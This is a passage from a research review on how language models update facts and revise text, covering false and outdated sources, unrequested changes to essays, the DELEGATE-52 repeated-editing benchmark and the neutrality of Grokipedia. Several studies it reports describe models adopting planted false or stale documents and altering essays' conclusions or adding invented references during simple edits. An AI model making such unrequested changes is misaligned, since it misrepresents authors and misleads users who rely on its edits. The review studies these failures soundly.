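| False source believed | Writes "21 shops", from a campaign leaflet that made up the number |
| Provisional report stated as settled | Writes "It has 43 shops" |
| Contradictory sentence left in | Adds the vote but keeps "The closure is a trial" |
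| Memory overrides the evidence | Keeps "38 shops" because its training data gave that number |

A reviewer with the report can catch "unanimously" and "34" by comparing the two texts. In Logan and colleagues' sample of 100 outputs, 14 had invented claims like the first and 21 had wrong numbers or dates like the second. Those rates come from a much weaker model than today's, but developers still have to guard against such errors. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that writes and maintains a wiki. Its designers list unsupported facts among the faults its pages can contain, and use a second round of model checks against the sources to find them.

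### False and outdated sources

Checking the update against its source does not help if the source is wrong. *RAGStress* (2026) tested this by giving five models questions along with documents. With sound documents, all five were right at least 98.6% of the time. Accuracy fell by 10 to 71 percentage points when the documents contained fluent false statements, but by at most 5 points when they were off-topic. DeepSeek R1 did worse with factually corrupted documents (50.4% correct) than with no documents (77.1%), and answered 99.9% correctly with sound ones.

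The wide range suggests that some models resist false documents much better than others, and those with more knowledge do not always resist them best. Knowledge would not help much with the Mill Street leaflet if the shop count is newer than the model's training data. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that a model adopted corrections to stored text nearly as readily when the new value was false as when it was true, as long as the correction named the question it applied to.

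An outdated source can also mislead a model. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then asked them again with one outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

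The wording of the request made a large difference. When the prompt only supplied the outdated document, a smaller Llama model gave up 30% of its correct answers and a smaller Qwen model gave up 37%. When the prompt also told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. That instruction is close to what FRUIT requires. An updating tool needs to prefer the supplied evidence over what it already knows, but this also makes it easier to mislead.

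Dates alone did little to help the models recognise outdated guidance. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and changed only the question's date, so that the guidance was sometimes still in force and sometimes not. The models' answers changed only slightly. When the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Someone asking for an update should therefore say which sources are no longer valid rather than rely on the model to infer it from the dates.

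### Provisional reports and facts that change

The sentence "It has 43 shops" matches the number in the report but omits that the count was provisional. If the final count is 41, that sentence will have been wrong from the start, but "a provisional count found 43 shops" will still be true. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) grades summaries partly on whether a claim keeps its "original meaning and epistemic strength", and a similar check would catch this omission.

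Asking a model for seamless text may make this problem worse. One prompt in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tells the model to add new information to a draft answer so that everything reads as if it came from a single source. An article on Mill Street edited this way could present a settled figure and a provisional one as equally certain.

An editor who knows which facts tend to change can take more care with them. In *NewsEdits 2.0*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared news sentences in which journalists updated a fact after publication with sentences in which they did not. Half of the updated sentences described a recent event, compared with 8% of the others. Developing events appeared in 30% of the updated sentences and none of the others. Statistics appeared in 28% of the updated sentences and 8% of the others. Opinion, analysis and general description were much more common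 in the sentences that stayed the same. The provisional shop count is a recent statistic, which is a type of fact that often changes.

Predicting which sentence will change is much harder. GPT-4 scored 15 out of 100 on F-score, which combines precision and recall. A smaller model trained for the task scored 25, and a former journalist scored 41. Some of the difficulty is due to chance, since newsrooms do not correct every outdated sentence.

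But even weak predictions were useful as warnings. Spangher and colleagues gave GPT-4 outdated sentences, such as one saying that the White House was on lockdown, and asked it questions such as whether people could visit now. Without a warning, it never declined to answer. With a general warning that the information might be out of date, it declined 99% of the time when the answer had probably changed, but also 30% of the time when it had not. When the warning included a prediction for that sentence, the rates were 96% and 11%. A label such as "recent figure, likely to change" might also help a model that is updating a text decide where to keep a date or a qualification.

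### Contradictions left in the text

EDIT5's article on Holli Sullivan gave her two current jobs. A reader might notice the conflict, but a language model that later uses the article as a source may pick the wrong job. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a model answered questions from a stored record. It got all 26 questions right when the record contained no conflict, but only 11 of 74 when the record contained both an older statement and its replacement. The replacement values were synthetic, so the model's own knowledge may also have led it to choose the older ones. *HoH* (2025), a test that mixes current and outdated passages, also found that outdated passages substantially reduced accuracy even when current ones were present.

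Removing the contradiction when the new information arrives would be better. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, built ERASE, a system that does this for a database of short factual statements. When a new document arrives, ERASE finds the stored facts most similar to it. A language model then classifies each fact as supported by the document, unaffected by it or made false by it. If a fact has become false, the model tries to rewrite it using the document and the related facts that still hold. If the rewrite fails, the model marks the fact as false. Finally, ERASE adds the new facts from the document.

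For example, if a database entry lists Mary and Bob as UPS employees and a document reports that UPS has fired Mary, ERASE can rewrite the entry to list only Bob. In the Carrowby article, the same procedure would compare the sentence "The closure is a trial" with the council's vote and mark the sentence for rewriting.

Li and colleagues tested ERASE with two models on questions about a stream of news articles. By the end of the stream, ERASE was more accurate than a standard system that only added new articles, by 13 percentage points with one model and about 6 with the other. It also raised accuracy on facts that changed at least twice during invented conversations, from 51% to 58% and from 55% to 65%.

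ERASE did not help much when a change had to be inferred. If Bob changes jobs, his list of coworkers changes too, even if nobody mentions it. On facts of this kind that had changed at least twice, ERASE scored 27% and 32%, no better than a version that stored separate facts without editing them. The search often failed to find the affected facts, since a statement about Jane's coworkers may not closely resemble a document about Bob's new job. Li and colleagues expected stronger models to do better.

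Revising related facts together also increases the damage from a bad source. If the leaflet's figure of 21 shops were added to ERASE's database, ERASE might also rewrite a correct statement that Mill Street has more shops than the next street. Li and colleagues warn that false facts would spread this way, and recommend checking sources before adding them to the database. They also warn that a model's own mistakes could accumulate over many thousands of edits.

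### When the model's memory disagrees

In early tests, models tended to rely too much on memory. According to a review of this research in *BlindToChange* (2026), Longpre and colleagues replaced the answers in reference passages with different ones in 2021 and found that models tended to give the answer they had memorised. More recent models usually follow a current document. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, four open models did so in 97–100% of cases. For those models, at least, following an outdated document was a much more common problem than ignoring a current one.

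A model's memory can still interfere, especially with the facts that most need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that supplied text had the least influence on a model's answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. One possible reason is that the training data contains several versions of such facts, and the model may favour an old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found cases in which four models gave an outdated answer although other prompts showed that they had also learned the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt produced the newer answer in 61–81% of these cases. This is easy to try when asking for an update, though it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

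Unlike a plain question, an outdated article usually contains the same wrong answer the model remembers, which can make updating harder. Kortukov and colleagues tested models on real documents in 2024 and found that they failed to adopt new information less often than earlier studies had suggested, but that failure was more likely when the model's wrong answer also appeared in the text. A model that remembers 38 shops will read "38 shops" in the passage it has to correct, so the 97–100% from question-answering may be too optimistic for editing.

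## Unrequested changes in revised essays and repeatedly edited documents

A model that correctly updates the number of shops on Mill Street may also reword the sentence about the council's vote or soften the shop owners' complaint. A user who is checking the number may easily miss these other changes. Two projects from 2026 measured such changes. In one, people wrote essays with or without a model, and models also revised essays that students had drafted. In the other, models edited the same documents 20 times in a row. Neither project involved neutralising text or updating facts, but both tasks require a model to leave the rest of the text alone.

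### Essays written with a model's help

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly, meaning the model wrote less than 40% of their text. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

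GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued for or against, or took no side. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. If 40% of the people writing alone had taken no side, the figure for heavy users would be about 68%. The difference was statistically significant, but with only 27 heavy users, each essay changes their figure by almost four percentage points.

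It is less clear that the model caused the difference. The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money might be more willing to hand the essay to a model, and might also have written a neutral essay alone. Heavy users may differ in other ways too. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale.

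The 68.9% figure leaves out the light users, so it can't show whether the model made people's essays more neutral or undecided people were just more likely to use it heavily. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would help separate these explanations, because random assignment should have given both groups a similar share of undecided people. If the model made essays more neutral, the group with access would have a higher proportion of neutral essays. If undecided people just chose to use the model heavily, the two proportions would be about the same, because the light users would have taken sides unusually often.

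The questionnaire before the essay did not ask participants what they thought about money and happiness, so some of the neutral essays may have reported their writers' views accurately. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone. They may therefore have had little reason to correct them.

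### Revising 86 student essays

The second part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection because it starts from drafts that people had already written. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, in the style of an opinion piece for a local newspaper. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. They used five instructions:

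- General: revise the essay.
- Minimal: rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count.
- Grammar: revise the essay for grammar.
- Completion: finish the essay, given only its first paragraph.
- Expansion: add more detail and depth.

To compare meaning, the researchers used embeddings of whole essays, which place texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. The shifts were largest when the models were told to complete or expand an essay, as expected, since those instructions ask for new material. But the researchers also found shifts they considered worrying when the instructions asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

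The minimal results are less surprising because the instruction said "rewrite", and a model that rewrites every sentence at the same length has followed it. When given the expert's comments, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the essays' vocabulary more under the minimal instruction than under the general one. On a measure of how much the mix of words differs from the first draft, where 0 means no difference, its minimal revisions averaged 0.57 and its general ones 0.48. The students' revisions were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. The minimal results therefore do not show what happens when a user asks a model to change as little as possible, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did with GPT-4.

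The grammar instruction is a better test of whether models make unrequested changes, but it conflicted with the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. When the models received both, the average shift in one set of embeddings was 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. With the grammar instruction alone, the shifts were 0.012 and 0.013, about two-thirds smaller. Embeddings also reflect style and vocabulary, so it is hard to tell from a shift of 0.012 whether any claim in the essay changed.

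Claude 3.5 Haiku, revising a student's essay for grammar, made several changes that did not correct the grammar. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. The model changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It still concluded that America was not ready, which no longer follows from the reason given. It also deleted "perhaps" and added a claim that tension over the cars would last until production costs fell.

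GPT-5 mini's general revision of another essay strengthened its support for self-driving cars. The student had listed four objections but concluded that the benefits outweighed them. The revision kept the benefits but reduced the objections to an admission that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. It then called continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", a stronger endorsement than the student had given.

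Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they support this with examples like these rather than a count. To get a count, someone could ask readers to state each version's position without telling them which came first, and record how often the position changed.

### Neutral text that misreports its author

Some of the models' revisions made an essay less committed, while others made it more favourable to self-driving cars. The general revisions also made the essays both more impersonal and more emotional. Pronouns fell by 40–60%, mostly because the models removed first-person writing. Words with positive associations rose by 37–54% and words with negative associations by 24–38%. The students' own revisions usually changed these measures by less than 5%. An editor who takes an impersonal style as a sign of neutrality could miss the added emotive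 words.

Even when a revision does make an essay more neutral, that may be a mistake. Suppose one of the shop owners on Mill Street writes to the newspaper:

> The closure ruined my business, and the council should reverse it.

A model asked to improve the letter returns this:

> The closure has had both benefits and drawbacks, and the council may wish to review it.

The second version is more neutral about the closure, but it no longer includes the owner's opinion. An opinion piece should state its author's position, so an edit that removes the position misrepresents the author. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how models revise personal narratives, suggests that such changes may matter more when the text is about the writer's own life.

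An encyclopedia article has no author whose opinion an editor must preserve. If the article calls Pell's plan reckless in its own voice, a neutralising edit should remove the judgement. But articles also report what other people think. "The shops' owners blamed the street's closure" is a factual statement about the owners. If a model changes it to "The shops' owners said that several factors may have contributed", the new sentence sounds more balanced but is false, and it violates the NPOV policy by misrepresenting the owners' view. A detector that scores only tone might still rate it as more neutral.

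The essay study does not show how often models make this mistake when neutralising. Its instructions never mentioned bias, and a whole opinion essay gives a model much more to change than one Wikipedia sentence does. But a request for neutrality may make a model more likely to soften strong opinions, including ones that the text attributes correctly. A useful test would mix sentences that state an opinion in the article's own voice with sentences that attribute the same opinion to a named person. The model should change only the first kind. In tests on Wikipedia sentences, GPT-4 and other models sometimes flagged correctly attributed opinions as bias, which gives some reason for concern.

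### Rewriting arguments and summarising texts

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about argument rewriting. They asked models to improve arguments from several collections, including the same self-driving car essays, and compared the versions using 57 automatic measures. Their main results come from four open models that are now old, the strongest being a version of Llama 3.1.

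The models shortened most of the texts, except for a collection of very short arguments, which they made about 40% longer. They mostly worked by combining sentences. In the first drafts of the car essays, Llama merged sentences about 5.5 times per essay, but added or deleted a whole sentence less than once per essay on average. The rewrites of those drafts also had about five fewer premises (reasons that support a claim) each. Merging could account for some or all of this drop, because the program that counted premises assigned each sentence to one category and would count two reasons merged into one sentence as one. A person would have to compare the essays to find out which reasons had survived.

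Huber and Niklaus also found that Llama tended to make the tone more neutral. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average fell from 0.13 to 0.11. Many individual texts moved much more than the average, with 335 becoming clearly more negative and 211 clearly more positive, while 203 changed little. These results are compatible with Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that models used more emotional language, because the scale measures the balance between positive and negative wording, while Abdulhai and colleagues counted each separately. A text that gains both praise and criticism can stay close to zero. For example, "The brilliant plan had disastrous results" might score as neutral even though its wording is not.

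The two papers also differ on whether rewriting changed the meaning. Huber and Niklaus concluded that it did not, partly from reading a small sample of ten texts from each collection. The automatic measures were not designed to catch a reversed comparison like the one in the grammar edit. Huber and Niklaus also found that when an essay contained references, Llama sometimes added invented ones, which are unsupported content even if the argument stays the same. In a blind comparison, two reviewers preferred the rewritten arguments 79% of the time, but as with GPT-4's edits of Wikipedia sentences, this preference doesn't show that the rewrites were faithful.

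Summaries provide a larger sample of changes in tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o mini labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. The rate was 22–26% for news across the four models, while for reviews it was 14.5–16% for three models and 34.5% for Phi-3 Mini, a small model.

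Complete reversals were rare. In the news interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral (9–13% of summaries), followed by neutral to negative (7–9%). In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. A change from negative to neutral could correct a slant or obscure what the speaker said, and the label does not distinguish between the two.

A label can also change when the summary is reasonably faithful. One reviewer praised a tablet's design and apps, complained about its storage and speakers, and decided to return it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative. The summary left out some of the praise, but it correctly reported the complaints and the decision to return the tablet. Some of the 21.86% may therefore reflect the labelling method more than unfaithful summaries.

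Telling a model to preserve the tone hardly helped. Alessa and colleagues told one Llama model that it was an unbiased summariser and should not omit any part of the text, alter its sentiment or introduce framing bias. The rate of changed labels fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for news and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews. These are old models, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better. Summarising is also harder than editing, because a summary has to leave things out, while an editor can keep a sentence as it is. A reviewer can then check whether the sentence is still there.

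### DELEGATE-52: twenty edits in a row

The essay study covered a single revision, but people often edit a working document many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a test of how a document's content changes over a long series of edits. It covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, programming, recipes, fiction and music notation, and uses real documents that the researchers found online.

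Scoring an edit normally requires a reference edit, which would take a lot of work to produce for so many kinds of document. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using edits that a second instruction can undo. In one accounting task, the model splits a ledger into one file for each type of expense. In a new session, it then has to merge those files back into a single ledger in date order. If both edits are correct, the final ledger contains the same information as the original.

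If *s* is the original document, the two steps are

*t* = the model's edit of *s* using the forward instruction

*ŝ* = the model's edit of *t* using the reverse instruction

and the reconstruction score is the similarity between *s* and *ŝ*, where 100% means that all the content survived. The model does not see *s* during the second step, so it cannot copy the original. Each pair of edits counts as two interactions. The main experiment chained ten pairs together, for 20 interactions, and compared the result of each pair with the original document.

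Measuring word overlap would not work well here, because a tiny change can matter a lot. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document. The one for recipes gives 40% of the score to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not.

This table shows the average scores for some of the 19 models.

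| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

By the end, the best three models had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. These percentages are losses in the score, so a 25% loss does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 percentage points apart after 20. Most of the neutralisation and updating benchmarks test one edit at a time, so their results could not have predicted this gap.

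Python code was an exception. Laban and colleagues called a model "ready" for a kind of document if it still scored at least 98% after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models were ready for Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready for only 11 of the 52 kinds of document. Models generally did better on code and highly structured text than on ordinary prose, which is closer to an encyclopedia article.

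### Large errors and the effect of tools

Most edits did almost no damage, but a few did a lot. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a pair of edits lowered the score by at least ten percentage points. These failures accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. By the 20th interaction, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had contained at least one. Gemini's average loss of 19% therefore combines many documents that survived fairly well with some that it badly damaged.

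Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, while the strongest models mostly kept the content but altered it, for example by giving an entry a wrong value. An altered entry can be harder for a reviewer to notice than a missing paragraph.

Several conditions made the losses worse. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but 59.9% for documents of about 10,000. The main experiment also gave models related documents that they didn't need for the task, and removing these raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. When the researchers continued to 100 interactions, its score dropped below 60%, though later edits did less damage than earlier ones.

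Giving the models tools did not help. In the main experiment, a model had to write out the whole document after every edit, so it had many chances to make copying errors. A model that can run code should make fewer, because it can change one line and leave the rest of the file alone. But when Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools to read files, write files and run code, all four did worse than without them, by about six percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

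One reason is that the models often used the tools to write out whole files anyway. GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. The tools also gave the models more text to process. The researchers used a basic set-up and deliberately left out tasks that a short program could complete, so the result does not show that a well-designed editing tool would fail.

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, responds to discussion of the DELEGATE-52 paper. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, not a measure of how useful AI systems are. Products can add verification, human review and tools built for a particular kind of document. The reply does not withdraw the results, and puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions.

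It also doesn't add scores for newer models. The newest model in the original test dates from March 2026, and scores had been rising quickly. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came 16 months later. The strongest models of late 2026 probably lose less than 25%, but we can't determine how much less from the trend.

### What repeated edits could do to an article

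DELEGATE-52 measures whether the content the user did not want to change survives, which both neutralisation and updating require. It cannot test either task directly, because neither is reversible. Once a model has deleted "reckless" from the article about Nora Pell, or replaced 38 shops with 43, nobody can restore the original from the edited text alone.

Its edits are also much more demanding than changing a job title. Laban and colleagues found that tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging files, were harder than local changes. A model that updates one sentence of a short article should therefore do less damage than the table suggests. Neutralising a whole long article is closer to the edits tested, because the model may have to reconsider every paragraph.

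People are more likely to update a text repeatedly than to neutralise it repeatedly. An article about Mill Street might need a new shop count every year, with each update starting from the previous version. If the model changes the year of the closure from 2021 to 2012 during one update, the wrong year will be part of the text that the next model is told to preserve. A report about shop numbers would not reveal the mistake. Repeated neutralisation could cause a similar problem if each pass softened the owners' complaint a little more. There was an early sign of this in Schick and colleagues' older PEER model, whose neutralising edits matched the reference less often after extra passes.

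Because a few bad edits caused most of the damage in DELEGATE-52, comparing the text before and after every edit should catch much of it, provided someone checks the whole article and not only the sentence that needed updating. Comparing the latest version with one that a person has checked would also reveal small changes that built up over several edits. This is especially important for an encyclopedia such as Grokipedia, where a model repeatedly edits its own articles.

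Software can also prevent some of the errors. EDIT5 copied unchanged sentences by number, and a modern editing tool could similarly accept replacements only for the sentences a model selects and copy the others from the old version. The model could still get the new shop count wrong, but it could not accidentally change the closure date.

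## Grokipedia: was the rewritten encyclopedia more neutral?

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia whose articles were written by Grok, a language model, or adapted by it from Wikipedia. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, launched it on 27 October 2025. The next day it had 885,279 articles (Paoli, 2025), compared with more than seven million on English Wikipedia.

Musk said he wanted to correct Wikipedia's political bias. In a post that *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* quotes, he argued that Wikipedia accepts "legacy media propaganda" as a valid source and so becomes an extension of it. He was objecting to the NPOV policy as well as to particular articles, because the policy relies on published sources that he distrusts.

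Grok's full instructions are not public, so the main evidence is what Musk has said about them. In September 2025, he described Grok evaluating sources such as Wikipedia pages, then rewriting them to remove falsehoods, correct half-truths and add "the missing context" (Michigan Public, 2025). Four days after the launch, he said his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and "add, modify and delete". *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) quotes him explaining that this meant researching the rest of the internet, fixing mistakes and adding "a lot more context".

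Neither description mentions tone, attribution or due weight. The instruction is closer to updating facts than to making text neutral, and it leaves Grok to decide which context is missing. In an article on Mill Street, Grok could follow it by adding either the retail survey or complaints from three more angry shopkeepers.

### Adapted and rewritten articles

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole site, between 28 and 30 October 2025. Of these, 56% had a footer attributing the content to Wikipedia under its Creative Commons licence. Grok generally followed Wikipedia less closely in the 44% without the footer.

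To compare the two encyclopedias, Triedman and Mantzarlis cut each article into overlapping 250-token passages and computed an embedding for each. They then matched passages from the two versions of an article and measured how similar their embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the footer and 0.77 for those without.

The footer is an imperfect guide to how much Grok changed. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station had no footer, but it reproduced Wikipedia's text, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, treated every page with the footer as an unchanged copy. But Bayer and Mitchsavl (2026), in *To wiki, perchance to groki*, a research review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, point out that exact copies would score 1.0, not 0.90. The 56% also applies only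 to the launch version, and *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that more recent versions appear to rely less directly on Wikipedia's text.

Articles on contested subjects changed the most. Among 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93% had no footer, and the average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles. Articles on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament also averaged below 0.8. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite a page if it had many references or if editors had recently been undoing each other's changes. If argument among editors makes articles more neutral, these pages should have been among Wikipedia's more neutral ones, though they are also where Wikipedia's critics see the most bias.

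A similarity score shows where Grok changed the text but not whether the change made it more neutral. Inserting "reckless" into a long article would hardly lower the score, while fixing a one-sided article could lower it a lot. Judging neutrality requires reading the articles. In one pair that Triedman and Mantzarlis print, on media bias in the United States, Grok removed one judgement made in the encyclopedia's own voice and added another. Wikipedia's version said that responsible journalism became hard to sustain and "the floodgates opened" to untrained writers. Grokipedia's version defined the subject as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of major outlets.

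### What happened to the sources

Under the due weight rule, a view's prominence in unreliable sources does not count, so a change in sources can change what an article should say. Triedman and Mantzarlis rated the sources using a list on which Wikipedia's editors classify about 880 frequently discussed websites and, separately, using scores from 0 to 1 that outside researchers had compiled from several ratings of news sites.

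| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites (Wikipedia's list) | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites (Wikipedia's list) | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites (Wikipedia's list) | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Citations to sites scoring 0.6 or more (outside ratings) | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted site, among those without the footer | 0.9% | 11.7% |

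The last row makes the change look larger than it is, because a longer article has more chances to include at least one bad source. The median article without the footer had an outline about 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's. The shares of citations are a fairer comparison, and they also got worse.

Wikipedia was bound to do well on its own editors' list, since they discourage one another from citing sites they distrust. If the list is unfair to conservative outlets, as some critics believe, part of the gap reflects that unfairness. The outside ratings do not have this problem, although their creators could share some of the editors' views. The list and the outside ratings also both leave out most of the sites that the two encyclopedias cite. But some of Grokipedia's new sources would be hard to defend on any rating. It cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars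 34 times, a tiny share of all its citations, while Wikipedia cited neither.

Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to data from Wikipedia, Grokipedia's main competitor. The paper discloses this and describes the research as independent. Triedman and Mantzarlis also released their data and code, so others can repeat the counts.

Some changes in sourcing were for the better. Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites included 19 academic ones, compared with two for Wikipedia. But its articles also cited about 1,000 conversations that users had held with Grok. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cited one that began with a request to "dig up some dirt" on him. An answer to such a request will be one-sided even if every statement in it is true.

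### Four language models as judges

Cited sources are only indirect evidence about the text. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (July 2026) used four models to assess the articles themselves. It compared 1,394 pairs of articles about people from 145 countries who had served in government. Each model read both articles about each politician and rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to 2 (strongly biased in favour), with 0 for neutral. The prompt defined neutrality in terms close to Wikipedia's policy, because Grokipedia has no definition of its own, and did not identify which encyclopedia an article came from.

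The table shows how often each judge rated an article neutral, and how far its ratings were from zero on average, ignoring the direction.

| Judge | Neutral: Grokipedia | Neutral: Wikipedia | Distance from zero: Grokipedia | Distance from zero: Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok-4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
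| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

All four rated Grokipedia less neutral, including Grok, although Grok saw the smallest difference.

To find out whom each encyclopedia favoured, the researchers gave every politician nine ideology scores, based on experts' ratings of the politician's party. They then estimated how the judges' ratings of the articles changed with each score. When a politician's party was one standard deviation further right on economics, the rating of the Grokipedia article rose by 0.22 points, while the rating of the Wikipedia article hardly changed. Wikipedia's slant was on social questions. On LGBT equality, the two encyclopedias were slanted about equally in opposite directions. When a politician's party was one standard deviation more supportive, the rating of the Wikipedia article rose by 0.08 points and that of the Grokipedia article fell by 0.10.

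### Could biased judges produce this result?

Claude found bias in three-quarters of all the articles and DeepSeek in about an eighth. This difference in strictness cannot explain the result of the comparison, because each judge applied its own standard to both encyclopedias. A judge's dislike of a particular politician would also affect both articles about that person. How biased an encyclopedia looks overall does depend on the judge, and all four judges gave the same rating only 24% of the time.

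It is a bigger problem if the judges share a bias about what counts as neutral. Suppose Wikipedia's article on a right-wing minister is slightly hostile, with a true rating of −0.3, and Grokipedia's is slightly favourable, at 0.1. Grokipedia's is closer to neutral. But if the judges regard Wikipedia's tone as neutral, they will rate every article 0.3 points too high. They will give Wikipedia's article 0 and Grokipedia's 0.4, and wrongly conclude that Wikipedia's is more neutral.

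Such a bias is plausible. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, and most of the studies reviewed in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* found that leading models lean left of centre. Using four judges does not remove an error that all four make. Most ratings stayed the same when the researchers removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt, but the models could have learned a similar definition in training.

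A bias shared by the judges would have to be fairly large to reverse the finding on economics. Grokipedia's ratings rose by 0.22 points per standard deviation and Wikipedia's by about zero. If the judges' bias added the same amount to both figures, that amount would have to exceed 0.11 for Wikipedia to be the more slanted of the two, and the gap between them would still be about 0.22. The study is therefore strong evidence that Grokipedia treats economically right-wing politicians more favourably than Wikipedia does, but weaker evidence about which is closer to neutral.

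Grok's ratings add a little evidence. Research on Grok's politics is mixed, but one comparison of eight prominent models found that only Grok leaned right. A model might also be expected to favor text from its own family. Even so, Grok's neutral rates differed by only four percentage points, though it may have learned much the same idea of neutrality as the other models.

The analysis also does not adjust for article length, and a longer article gives a judge more chances to find something slanted. It does not compare the models' ratings with people's either. Readers from the left and the right could rate a sample of the same articles without knowing which encyclopedia each came from. If both groups found Grokipedia less neutral, a shared bias among the models would be a much less likely explanation.

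### A stretched political spectrum

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a different method and found a different pattern. They compared the biographies of 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections. A classifier read each sentence and estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives, and the probability that its author supports liberals. They averaged each over the article and subtracted:

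lean = average *p*(supports conservatives) − average *p*(supports liberals)

A biography's shift is its lean in Grokipedia minus its lean in Wikipedia, so a positive shift is a move to the right.

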